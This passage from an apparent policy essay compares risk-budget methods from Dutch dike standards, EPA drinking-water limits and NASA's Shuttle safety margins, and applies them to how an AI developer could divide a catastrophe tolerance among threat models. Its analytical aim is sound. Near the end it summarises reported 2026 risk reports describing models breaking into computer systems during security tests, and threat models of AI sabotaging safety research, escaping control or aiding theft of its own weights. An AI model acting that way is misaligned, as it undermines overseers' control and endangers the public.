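Outsiders can check a cost more easily than a probability, because completed work leaves invoices and staff records, while a catastrophe that never happens leaves little evidence of how likely it was. But ORR does not routinely scrutinise companies' decisions about what is reasonably practicable. In one review, it found that Network Rail needed to monitor the costs of major safety programmes better and to repeat the test of reasonable practicability when costs changed significantly. ORR and Network Rail jointly hired the engineering firm Arup to examine five of Network Rail's case studies for that review, and *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* reports Arup's findings. An AI company has no regulator in ORR's position to commission such a review of what it costs to make a model safer, so it would have to invite one itself.

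## Dutch flood defences and US drinking water: keeping part of the limit back

The Netherlands decides how safe its dikes should be by weighing costs against lives and property, as Britain did for train protection. Dutch engineers normally set aside 30% of each limit for failures they cannot calculate. American drinking water regulators also hold back part of a limit, but less of it when they know more about where people's exposure comes from.

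### How safe a dike should be

More than half of the Netherlands is at risk of large-scale flooding. In February 1953 a flood in the south-west killed 1,800 people and cost about a tenth of a year's national output. The Delta Committee, which then advised the government, used a cost-benefit analysis to arrive at a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for one area, Central Holland. For other coastal areas it adjusted that standard for the damage a flood would do, but not for the cost of protection. In 1993 a committee on the river dikes compared only two standards, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had damaged the landscape.

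Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, recalculated the standards for the whole country. For each area, Kind minimised the combined cost of strengthening the dikes and the expected flood damage. This total is lowest when the last euro spent on dikes prevents one euro of expected damage. Each death counts as about €7 million of damage, a value that researchers derived from surveys of what households would pay to lower their risk. That is more than twice the value British railways use.

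The ratio D/C predicts most of the results, where D is the damage a flood would do in 2050 and C is the cost of making a flood ten times less likely. The best standard is a yearly flood probability of roughly 1/(38 × D/C). A simplified calculation gives a similar formula. If P is the yearly probability of a flood, expected yearly damage is D × P, which falls by D for each unit that P falls. Suppose the state pays 5.5% a year on the money it invests, which is the discount rate Kind used. Holding the probability at P then costs 0.055 × C × log₁₀(P₀/P) a year, where P₀ is the starting probability. As P falls, this cost rises at a rate of 0.055 × C/(2.303 × P), and setting that rate equal to D gives P = 1/(42 × D/C). Kind's full model also allows for economic growth and rising water.

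The same reasoning applies to AI threat models whose catastrophes differ in size. If one threat could kill ten times as many people as another, it would get a tenth as large a share of the risk tolerance, unless it were also harder to reduce.

Differences in cost can lead to very different standards. A flood would do about €71 billion of damage in the Betuwe, a river district, and about €75 billion in an area near Rotterdam. But a tenfold cut in risk costs €850 million in the Betuwe, where the dikes are long, and €348 million near Rotterdam. Kind's best standards are 1 in 2,700 for the Betuwe and 1 in 13,700 for the area near Rotterdam, so people in the Betuwe would face a flood about five times as often because they are more expensive to protect. Policymakers also considered group risk, the chance that one flood kills many people at once, and individual risk, the chance that a person in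 a given place dies in a flood. A limit on individual risk works like the ceiling in ALARP.

The estimates are rough. Kind tested them with 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs and found that a standard of 1 in 2,000 could reasonably be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. But the ranking of the areas hardly changed, and the analysis did not support a second Delta Committee's advice to make every standard at least ten times stricter. In 2012 the responsible minister accepted the results as a basis for legislation. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) estimates the saving at about €7.8 billion compared with following the committee's advice.

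### Dividing the limit for one stretch

ENW's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1*, a report from a Dutch network of flood-safety experts, explains that the new standards took effect in 2017 and that each one is the highest yearly probability of flooding the law permits for a stretch of dike. The old standards referred to water levels, so they covered water coming over a dike much better than water getting under it. When a national study calculated actual flood probabilities, most were two to five times higher than the old standards suggested. An important reason was that engineers had underestimated seepage erosion, in which water flowing beneath a dike carries away sand until the dike collapses.

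Engineers need more than a single limit for a whole stretch to work out how thick the clay and how high the crest must be, so the government's water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, divides the limit among the ways a dike can fail. Its *Achtergrondrapport Ontwerpinstrumentarium 2014* (2016) gives the standard percentages, and the last column applies them to a stretch with a limit of 1 in 3,000 a year.

| Way of failing | Share | Limit per year |
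|---|---|---|
| Water flowing or waves washing over the dike | 24% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Seepage erosion under the dike | 24% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Collapse of the inner slope | 4% | 1 in 75,000 |
| Damage to the protective covering, then erosion | 10% | 1 in 30,000 |
| A lock or sluice fails to close | 4% | 1 in 75,000 |
| Seepage erosion at such a structure | 2% | 1 in 150,000 |
| Such a structure breaks | 2% | 1 in 150,000 |
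| Everything else | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |

These limits cover the whole stretch, which might be 25 km long, but engineers design one cross-section at a time. They therefore divide each limit again by a factor that grows with the number of places that could fail independently. For overtopping the factor is at most about 3, because one storm hits the whole stretch at once and mainly the sections facing another way are spared. With a factor of 2, each cross-section must stay below 1 in 25,000. Similarly, if an AI developer runs thousands of copies of one model, copies that share a flaw will tend to fail together, so dividing a limit by the number of copies would be far too strict.

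Rijkswaterstaat based the percentages on the national study and on advice from engineering firms and research institutes. In *Factsheet faalkansbegroting*, a memo for the regional water authorities that manage the dikes, Knoeff (2016) explains that the cheapest division usually resembles the way a dike's present risk splits among its possible failures. The division of the 70% is therefore close to proportional, and was worked out once for the whole country. The government considered regional tables but found that they would barely differ.

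Dikes with the same probability of flooding can have different shapes, depending on the percentages chosen. If overtopping has a large share, water may come over more often, so the dike can be low but must be broad enough to be very stable. If slope failure has a large share, the dike can be narrow but must be higher.

Rijkswaterstaat and Knoeff both argue that a badly chosen division can waste money but cannot make a dike unsafe, because the shares never add up to more than the limit. That is true only if engineers correctly calculate the probability of each type of failure. When they underestimated seepage erosion, a dike could have met every requirement and still been too likely to fail.

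### What the 30% covers

The 30% covers loads and failures for which nobody had yet worked out rules under the new approach. Dutch engineers know about these dangers but cannot yet calculate them in the standard way. They may include those described in Rijkswaterstaat's *Dijken/dammen deel 5 Indirecte mechanismen* (2023), such as buildings, trees, pipelines or wind turbines on a dike, and burrowing animals. The 30% is not a reserve for the unknown, because Knoeff's footnote excludes surprises that come from poor maintenance or new knowledge.

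A developer that copied the 30% would need to decide what it should cover. Misalignment resembles the Dutch "everything else", since researchers have described it at length but can barely estimate its probability. If the developer put misalignment in the 30%, it would have nothing left for a threat model that appeared next year. To cover both, the developer would need one share for dangers it has named but cannot estimate, and a separate reserve for dangers it has not named.

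The Dutch have drawn on the 30% in one case, for stretches that are part dune and part dike. On a sandy coast, dune erosion gets 70% and everything else 30%, but the ordinary dike table gives dunes nothing. For the mixed stretches, Rijkswaterstaat moves 10 points from "everything else" to dune erosion, which leaves 20%. No other team's limit changes, and nobody has to draw up a new table.

### When engineers depart from the table

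The manager of a dike may change the percentages for a project. Rijkswaterstaat gives the example of a stretch where the ground rules out seepage erosion almost entirely. The manager can cut the share for seepage erosion from 24% to 4% and raise the share for a lock failing to close from 4% to 24%, which may save money on strengthening locks. A manager can also free up part of the limit by building a barrier that prevents seepage erosion, or can shift a little of the limit when a cheap earthen bank would take up slightly too much land. Any change applies to the whole stretch, so an easier limit for one section affects the others.

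Small changes to the shares have little effect on how strong a dike must be. For a 25 km stretch with a limit of 1 in 3,000, Knoeff gives safety factors for seepage erosion, which are how much stronger than the calculated load the dike must be. The factor is 1.50 if seepage erosion's share of the limit is 4%, 1.31 if it is 24%, and 1.24 if it is 48%. Doubling the share from 24% to 48% lowers the required strength by only about 5%. Knoeff advises managers to keep the shares in the table when changing them would hardly affect the total cost. The same advice applies when only a short section needs work and the ground is poorly understood, because strengthening the section costs less than the research needed to justify a looser limit.

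Dutch practice has since moved toward adding the risks up. Rijkswaterstaat's *Handleiding overstromingskansanalyse algemeen* (2023), the current general guide, has engineers use event trees to trace failure paths, the chains of events that lead from the first damage to a flood. According to *Raamwerk voor analyse overstromingskans geotechnische instabiliteit*, the older tools judged several kinds of slope failure separately, even though these depend on the same topsoil and water pressure, and did not fully account for what must happen between the first slip and a flood.

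Overlap of this kind makes separate limits stricter than they need to be. Suppose seepage erosion and overtopping each happen once in 12,500 years, always in the same storm. The chance of a flood from either is then 1 in 12,500 a year, but adding the two gives 1 in 6,250. *Werken met faalpaden deel 2*, a study of failure paths, points out that the fixed percentages no longer matter when engineers assess the flood probability of a whole stretch. Engineers who design with a separate safety factor for each failure still need to divide the limit somehow. A pooled sum also has no 30% set aside automatically, so a danger without a formula counts only if someone estimates it and adds it. The 2023 guide to indirect mechanisms partly replaces the 30% with decision rules for checking whether each such danger is relevant to a given dike.

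### How much of a safe dose may come from water

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar problem with chemicals that people may take in from food, air and household products as well as from drinking water. It estimates a reference dose, the daily amount a person can probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable harm. To leave room for the other sources, the EPA lets drinking water account for only part of that dose, which it calls the relative source contribution. The default is 20%, and the highest value is 80%.

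The agency sets the percentage with a decision tree. It first identifies who is most at risk and how they are exposed. It then asks whether it has good enough data to describe typical and high exposures from every source (it suggests at least 45 measurements as a rule of thumb). If the data are good and total exposure is already near or above the safe dose, officials decide case by case. If total exposure is lower and water is the only source with a limit, the EPA subtracts the other exposures from the safe dose and gives water the rest. If several sources have limits, it divides the dose in proportion to present exposure, which is the proportional-shares rule. If the data are poor, it uses rougher methods.

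| What the EPA knows | Share of the safe dose for water |
|---|---|
| Too little to judge how people are exposed | 20% |
| Other sources are significant, but there is no information on some of them | 20% |
| Other sources are significant, with some information on each | Calculated, between 20% and 50% |
| No other significant source, but few measurements | 50% |
| Good measurements of every source | Calculated, between 20% and 80% |

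The EPA keeps the ceiling at 80% even when its data are good, because exposures can change unpredictably, data are usually incomplete and some sources may be unknown. The remaining 20% is closer to a true reserve than the Dutch 30%, because covering unknown sources is one of its stated purposes.

But food and air use some of the safe dose withheld from water, so only the rest is a reserve. If food supplies 5% of the safe dose and water gets 80%, 15% is left in reserve. If food supplies 30% and the EPA subtracts it, water gets 70% and nothing is left. The agency warns that subtraction removes the cushion. An AI developer that wanted its reserve never to reach zero would have to set a minimum for the reserve itself, because capping one threat model's share would not guarantee that.

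For carcinogens that it assumes are harmful at any dose, the EPA does not apportion a limit among sources; it limits the added risk from drinking water and ignores the other sources. An AI developer's risk tolerance is not a harmless level of risk either, but it limits the total, so it has to be divided among threat models as a safe dose is divided between food and water.

### The perchlorate proposal

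In January 2026 the EPA published a proposal for perchlorate, a salt that gets into food and water and reduces the thyroid gland's uptake of iodide. Low thyroid hormone in early pregnancy can reduce a child's IQ. According to the Federal Register (2026), the EPA estimated that a daily dose of 3.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight would lower IQ by one point in the children of the most vulnerable mothers. It divided this by 3 to allow for differences between people and rounded the result to a safe daily dose of 1 microgram per kilogram.

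For a woman who weighs 60 kg, the safe dose is 60 micrograms a day. The EPA subtracted food and other sources and gave water 80%, or 48 micrograms. It assumed that she drinks about 2.1 litres a day, which allows about 23 micrograms per litre, and rounded this to a goal of 20. With the default share of 20% for water, the goal would have been about 6, so knowing more about the other sources made it more than three times as high. If water could have used the whole dose, the goal would have been about 28, which rounds to 30, so holding part of the dose back made it a third lower.

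The 20 micrograms is an unenforceable goal. The enforceable limit must be as close to the goal as feasible, but the EPA can relax it if the benefits do not justify the costs. The agency found that the benefits did not justify the costs at 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre, because few water systems contain that much perchlorate. It would have preferred not to regulate, but a court ruled in 2023 that it could not withdraw an earlier decision to do so. It has therefore asked for comments on all three limits and must sign a final rule by 21 May 2027, according to EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*.

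At 40 micrograms per litre, the woman in the example would get about 140% of the safe dose from water alone. At 80, she would get about 2.8 micrograms per kilogram, close to the dose the EPA linked to losing an IQ point. Keeping a reserve in the goal does not protect people if regulators can set the enforceable limit without it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing a target that includes a reserve while letting managers approve releases against a looser target.

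The history of the proposal also shows that a reserve can do little about errors in the total. The EPA used a level of concern of 15 micrograms per litre in 2008, considered levels as low as 4 in 2009, and proposed a goal of 56 in 2019. The highest is 14 times the lowest, whereas raising the share for water from 20% to 80% quadruples the result.

### A fixed reserve or a shrinking one

The Dutch hold back the same 30% on nearly every dike, however well engineers understand the ground, while the EPA can reduce the share it withholds from 80% to 20% as evidence accumulates. An AI developer could set its reserve either way.

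A fixed reserve gives teams stable limits. If a developer with a 1% tolerance always reserves 30% of it and divides the rest equally among three threat models, each team knows that its limit is about 0.23% and can plan safeguards around it for years. Nobody can argue the reserve down just before a release. But the developer gains nothing by looking for new dangers, since the reserve stays at 30% whether it has searched thoroughly or not at all.

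Letting the reserve shrink would give the developer a reason to search for new threat models. The developer might begin by reserving 50% of its overall limit and reduce this to a minimum of 20% as outside testers looked for new threat models and stopped finding any. Each team's limit would then rise from about 0.17% to 0.27%. For a threat model with a baseline risk of 2%, the required cut in risk would fall from twelvefold to 7.5-fold, which might be worth much more to the developer than the testers cost.

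The reward also tempts developers to search carelessly, because a careless search finds nothing as well. The EPA asks for measurements that other people can check, and a developer would need something similar, such as a record of what the testers tried and whether they could find dangers that the developer had planted. The people whose limits would rise should not run the search. The reserve should go back up when a new model has abilities that the old one lacked, because evidence about the old model is of little use in judging the new dangers.

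In *Risk Assessment for Chemicals in Drinking Water*, Howd, Brown and Fan (2004) found few cases in which the EPA had given water anything but the default 20% of the safe dose. They concluded that the figure was "based on tradition, not data" and might be overprotective. Their own employer, California's environmental health agency, set its own goals for 69 chemicals and relied on judgment more often. It gave water 80% of the safe dose for dalapon, a weedkiller that farmers no longer used. For nickel, it gave water 30%, although water supplied only about 11% to 17% of people's intake, because the body absorbs nickel more easily from water than from food. The World Health Organization used 10% for most chemicals. The 80% for perchlorate shows that the EPA's share can rise when someone gathers the evidence, but a developer's large initial reserve will probably stay large unless somebody has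 the job of reviewing it.

### Paying for dangers nobody has found

An obvious objection to a reserve is that teams must do expensive work on known dangers to make room for unknown ones. If a developer reserves 30% of its tolerance, each team must cut its risk by a further factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That work does not make an unidentified danger less likely. If no such danger exists, the developer has reduced risk further than it promised. If one exists and has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer exceeds its 1% tolerance anyway.

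But the tolerance covers every catastrophe the system might cause. A developer that lets its known risks fill the whole 1% is assuming that the unknown ones add nothing, which is almost certainly false for a new technology. Until someone identifies the unknown risks, the developer can deliberately reduce only the known ones to keep the total down. It can also pay to search for the unknown ones, and recover part of that cost if the reserve shrinks as a result.

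How much a reserve adds to safety requirements depends on how quickly they tighten as each share shrinks. For dikes, it adds little. If Rijkswaterstaat divided the 30% reserve among the other failures, the share for seepage erosion would rise from 24% to about 34%. Judging by Knoeff's figures, the required safety factor would drop from 1.31 to about 1.27. Rijkswaterstaat made a similar calculation for cutting the reserve from 30% to 10% and concluded that the effect on designs would be irrelevant. The strength a dike needs changes slowly with its allowed probability of failure, so a moderate reserve raises the required strength by only a few percent.

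The work needed to reduce AI risk might follow the same kind of curve, but nobody knows. If each tenfold cut in a threat model's risk takes a fixed number of staff-years, a 30% reserve adds about 15% of that number for each threat model, and an 80% reserve adds about 70%. If halving a threat model's share of the limit doubles the work instead, a 30% reserve increases the work by 43% and an 80% reserve multiplies it by five. A developer that has run out of safeguards for one threat model might have to hold back a more capable AI model to make room for the reserve. It could instead take the reserve from the threat models whose risk is easier to reduce, and leave the difficult one's share unchanged.

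The objection is reasonable when the reserve is too small to matter. Before 2017, Dutch flood probabilities were two to five times what the old standards implied, so the excess was at least as large as the whole limit. A 30% reserve would have covered less than a third of that excess, and NASA's early estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk were off by more. A reserve can cover a new danger about the size of those a developer already manages. If a danger is several times larger than the whole tolerance, the developer needs a way to find it early and the authority to stop the release.

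## The Space Shuttle: how much risk the analysis missed

A reserve of 30%, like the one Dutch engineers keep for their dikes, is large enough only if the dangers left out of the calculation are smaller than those included. For the Space Shuttle, the omitted dangers were several times larger. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. It later worked out how dangerous the early flights had been and used the result to suggest how much of a risk tolerance designers should hold in reserve.

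### What people thought before Challenger

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

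The record of past rockets suggested a much higher risk. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that careful inspection might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such boosters, so even if each failed only once in 100 flights, they would destroy about one flight in 50. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people, and argued that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

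Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that outside analysts disagreed as widely. In 1982 one firm relied on engineering judgement and estimated the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another made more use of failure data and estimated it at about 1 in 35.

Feynman also estimated the main engines' risk from undiscovered faults. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. Engineers seemed to have fixed many of the causes, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds meant a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The Shuttle had three engines but would survive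 some failures, so Feynman concluded that surprises alone made the engine risk at least 1 in 500 per mission. Known but unsolved faults would add to that. The managers' figure for all engine failures was 1 in 100,000, a two-hundredth of Feynman's estimate for surprises alone.

An AI developer could borrow part of this method by recording how often its testers find a new threat model. If they found 13 in one year and three in the next, planning for none in the third would be rash. The developer would still have to estimate the probability that a new threat model leads to catastrophe.

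### How NASA reconstructed the risk

By 2011 NASA had a detailed probabilistic risk assessment of the Shuttle. Analysts had listed the sequences of events that could destroy the vehicle, estimated the probability of each, and added them up, using what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights and two accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied this assessment to the Shuttle as it was at important points in its history, starting with the first flight.

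Benjamin and colleagues report a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), relaying a newspaper report, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Both estimates of the early risk are around 1 in 10, ten times what the engineers had thought and about 10,000 times what the managers had.

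The risk changed in jumps. Redesigning the boosters after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and protecting the boosters' nose caps, which had been shedding debris, cut it by a further 53%. Then NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More foam broke off and hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. Vent holes in the foam more than halved the risk, and changes after Columbia cut it by another 35%. Together, these changes would have cut the risk from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 67, so smaller improvements must account for the rest of the fall to 1 in 90.

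To find out how much of the early risk an analyst could have missed, Benjamin and colleagues changed two probabilities in the model for the first flight. One was for the catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, which destroyed Challenger, and the other was for debris striking the Shuttle during ascent, which fatally damaged Columbia. They replaced both with the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme, as if neither accident had happened. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Just before Challenger's last flight, the reconstructed risk was about five times what a full analysis would have predicted at the time, and before the 87th flight it was about three times.

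These ratios depend on what a competent analyst would have believed about the boosters. Benjamin and colleagues in effect assume that, without the accident, the analyst would have thought the early boosters were as safe as the redesigned ones. But the record of other rockets was available in 1981. Adding the 1 in 50 risk that Feynman considered achievable for two boosters would raise the estimate for the first flight from 1 in 42 to about 1 in 23, and the true risk would then be less than twice the estimate. Better use of old failure data would have removed much of the gap between the estimate and the true risk without any margin.

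### Underrated rather than unknown

Before the fatal Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA engineers knew that the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints, could fail in the cold, and that foam from the tank could damage the Shuttle. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the design had failed. Similarly, NASA had not checked its models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions before Columbia was lost.

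In both accidents, a failure in one part of the vehicle also damaged another. Gas from the booster reached the fuel tank, and foam from the tank broke the edge of the wing. Testing one subsystem at a time rarely reveals such a sequence, and it is too expensive to test the whole vehicle in flight conditions often enough to find it.

A complete list of threat models is not enough for an AI developer. Anthropic claims in its 2026 risk reports that its list of pathways is sufficient, but NASA's list included both of the dangers that killed its Shuttle crews. The Shuttle is therefore better evidence for adding a safety margin to each estimate than for keeping a reserve against unidentified dangers.

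Nuclear power gives some evidence about how large the reserve should be. In 1975 an American study estimated the risk of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 15,000 years and had three core-melt accidents, a rate four times as high. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a risk the study had covered. Three Mile Island became serious largely because of poor instruments in the control room, and Chernobyl because operators did things that the risk analyses of the time left out. If two-thirds of the risk lay outside the analysis, the reserve would have needed to be two-thirds of the tolerance. Three accidents are too few to establish the proportion, but they make a 30% reserve look low for a new technology.

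### How far to trust the reconstruction

The accident record does little to confirm the 1 in 10 figure, because losing exactly one Shuttle in the first 25 flights was almost equally likely under the reconstruction (about 19%) and under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 (about 20%). Confidence in the reconstruction has to come from the engineering in the model, such as tests of how O-rings behave and counts of debris strikes.

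Hindsight could make the figure too high or too low. Analysts who have studied two accidents for years may overrate the faults that caused them, while any fault that has never appeared is still missing from the model. Hamlin acknowledges that it is easy to point to risks that are obvious after 30 years. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time". NASA could not have known the exact number, but that hardly excuses the estimate of 1 in 100,000, since Feynman's arithmetic used data that NASA already had.

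### NASA's guidance on margin

NASA (2014), in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, advises its programmes to keep a margin for "unknown and underappreciated" risk. Unknown risks are those that nobody has identified, and underappreciated risks are those whose probability or severity analysts have underestimated because they do not understand them well enough. The margin therefore serves as both a reserve and a safety margin.

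The method starts with a limit on the total probability of loss. Managers divide it by a safety performance factor, K, the ratio of total risk to known risk, to get the limit that designers must meet for known risks. In NASA's example, a total limit of 1 in 100 and a K of 5 leave 1 in 500 for known risks. The remaining fraction, 1 − 1/K, or 80% in this case, is reserved for unknown risks.

| K | Fraction held back | When it applies | Main evidence |
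|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 2 | 50% | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta rocket |
| About 3 | 67% | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and no priority for safety, or greater pressure but safety first | Atlas rocket |
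| About 5 | 80% | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle |
| About 10 | 90% | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology well beyond past experience | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

Every row except the first also depends on management. A hierarchical organisation, in which warnings travel upward with difficulty, needs a larger K.

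The rockets provide more data than the Shuttle. Of the first five launches of each type, 28% failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. But analysts had not assessed the risks of most of these rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how far the failure rate eventually fell. Some of the values are rough. For example, they estimated Delta's K at about 1, but the table uses Delta to support a K of 2.

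NASA warns that the numbers illustrate a way of thinking and that other readings of the data may be equally valid. The margin is also a best estimate, because NASA judged that it could not justify a high-confidence figure for unknown risk. By comparison, it sets its cost reserves high enough to be 70% confident of staying within budget. A project that follows the table could therefore easily have more hidden risk than its margin covers.

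The table also assumes a full analysis of the known risks. In 1995 NASA assessed only the propulsion and three systems of the orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, and estimated a risk of 1 in 131. The reconstruction implies the risk was then roughly 1 in 35. An AI developer's estimate for misalignment is probably less complete than that 1995 assessment.

Most AI developers work with new technology under heavy commercial pressure, which suggests a K of 5 or more. With a K of 5, a developer with a 1% tolerance would allow 0.2% for all its identified threat models combined. If it had three and gave them equal shares, each would get about 0.07%, and a threat model with a baseline risk of 3% would need a 45-fold cut instead of a ninefold one. The developer should not combine the 0.8% it holds in reserve with generous margins on each estimate, because K already accounts for underestimated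 dangers.

NASA uses a ratio because it expects work on known dangers to reduce hidden ones too. After Columbia, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same photographs could also show micrometeoroid damage. The ratio fails when the fix is narrow. If a developer with 1% known risk and 4% hidden risk cuts the known part to 0.2% by blocking specific questions about pathogens, the hidden risk is still 4%. Stronger security, or the ability to shut a model down quickly, might reduce both. A developer that relies on a ratio should therefore prefer broad safeguards, even when a narrow one would lower a single estimate more easily.

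### Buying flights from companies

After the Shuttle, NASA's Commercial Crew Program hired private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. For such missions, NASA sets a threshold, the highest probability of losing the crew that it will accept on early flights, and a stricter goal for later ones. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that both are meant to cover actual risk, although the policy did not specify how to allow for the part of that risk that is unknown.

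One proposal is to divide the burden of proof. The company must show that its known risk is below the requirement, and the NASA office that hired it must show that the requirement leaves enough margin for risks the analysis missed. This arrangement is useful when the company is under schedule pressure, because it would otherwise have a reason to argue for a small margin. AI developers set their own tolerances and usually have no customer in NASA's position, so a regulator or an independent board would have to choose the margin.

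NASA's example for a capsule with a launch escape system starts with the Shuttle's known risk of about 1 in 50. A study had found that an escape system would save the crew in about 80% of accidents during ascent, which reduces the risk to 1 in 250. Doubling that to allow for unknown risk gives a threshold of 1 in 125. A reserve for unknown risk limits known risk only if someone fixes the total first. Here the threshold follows from what engineers can achieve, so a larger allowance for unknown risk loosens it. If the multiplier K had been 5 instead of 2, the threshold would have been 1 in 50 and the designers' target would still have been 1 in 250.

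The example also shows why it helps to divide a risk limit among the phases of a flight. By NASA's estimate, about 23% of the Shuttle's known risk arose in orbit or during re-entry, when a launch escape system is useless. NASA treated this as a small correction. But if the escape system removes 80% of the ascent risk and none of the rest, 38% of the original risk remains, not 20%. The known risk is then about 1 in 130, well above the target of 1 in 250. Orbit and re-entry alone contribute about 1 in 220, which already exceeds the target, and separate limits for each phase would have made this immediately clear.

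NASA suggests that engineers who divide a risk limit among a system's parts also give a share to the interfaces between them. For the risk of a failed abort, each of the escape system's motors would get a share, and so would the connections between them. AI developers could likewise give a share to dangers that cross between threat models, such as a misaligned model that helps a criminal steal its own weights.

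### Catastrophes that teach nothing

NASA expects the margin to shrink as flights expose faults. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve for both the rockets and the Shuttle, in which total risk halves about every 40 flights. But in Hamlin's reconstruction, the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and large improvements came only after NASA had learned where the danger was from events such as the two accidents. A developer should therefore reduce its reserve when it finds and fixes a fault, not simply because time has passed.

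Safe flights also misled people. If the reconstructed risks are right, the chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed was only about 7%, compared with 79% at the engineers' 1 in 100. Just before Challenger's last flight, anyone judging by the record alone would have favoured the engineers' figure by about 11 to 1. According to Big Think, NASA gave crews no means of escape after the test flights because it believed those flights would resolve all the unknowns. An AI developer will learn even less from its own record. If its true risk of catastrophe were 5% a year, five times a 1% tolerance, it would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

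The Shuttle programme survived its accidents and could correct its risk estimates. An AI developer might do the same after a billion-dollar cyberattack, since investigators could trace the attack and engineers could change the safeguards. A developer could also learn from a pandemic, but only after harm nobody would accept, and if a misaligned system permanently escaped human control, there might be no later release to improve. The developer cannot plan to refine a rough margin after disasters like these, so it has more reason to start with a K of 10 than a K of 2.

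Near misses are the main substitute for accident data. O-rings eroded and foam struck the Shuttle repeatedly before either fault killed anyone, but NASA officials took each safe landing as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. An AI developer could decide in advance which harmless events count as failures. If a model got past a filter in testing, for example, the developer would raise its risk estimate for that threat model and restore the reserve until engineers understood the cause.

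## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: four threat models rated side by side

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its rating of misalignment risk after several of them broke into real computer systems during security tests. The break-ins caused no catastrophe, but Anthropic still counted them as a reason for doubt, unlike NASA's managers when foam struck the Shuttle and it landed safely.

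The new rating appears in the second of two Anthropic risk reports, a 186-page document published on 14 August. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. Anthropic's system cards describe one model at a time, but the risk reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff can use, and assess the safeguards as well as the models. A company's risk budget would need to cover the same things.

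### The four threat models

In one threat model, an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. The February report calls this sabotage, and the August report calls it misalignment in high-stakes settings. Another threat model is automated research, which could speed up a field such as weapons development, or AI itself, enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control.

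The other two concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls weapons "non-novel" when individuals or small groups with basic technical training might make them with a model's help. "Novel" weapons would come from well-resourced teams and could do as much damage as COVID-19 or far more.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, cover the August ratings in detail.

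| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, and February's rating corrected to low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

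### One scale and no total

By August, all four threat models had the same rating. Anthropic does not give a total probability of catastrophe or divide one among the threat models. In February, it concluded that the risk from each threat model was low, and that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society because the beneficial things it can do by staying in business outweigh these risks. The February report's section on overall risk is less than a page long.

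This comes close to the equal-shares rule, since every threat model faces the same standard whatever its baseline risk or difficulty. Aviation regulators also apply one limit to every catastrophic failure condition, but they derived it from a total risk limit and an assumed count of 100 such conditions. Anthropic has not published a total or defined "low". Four low ratings would fit within a 1% annual tolerance if "low" means at most 0.25% a year, but they could add up to nearly 4% if it means at most 1%.

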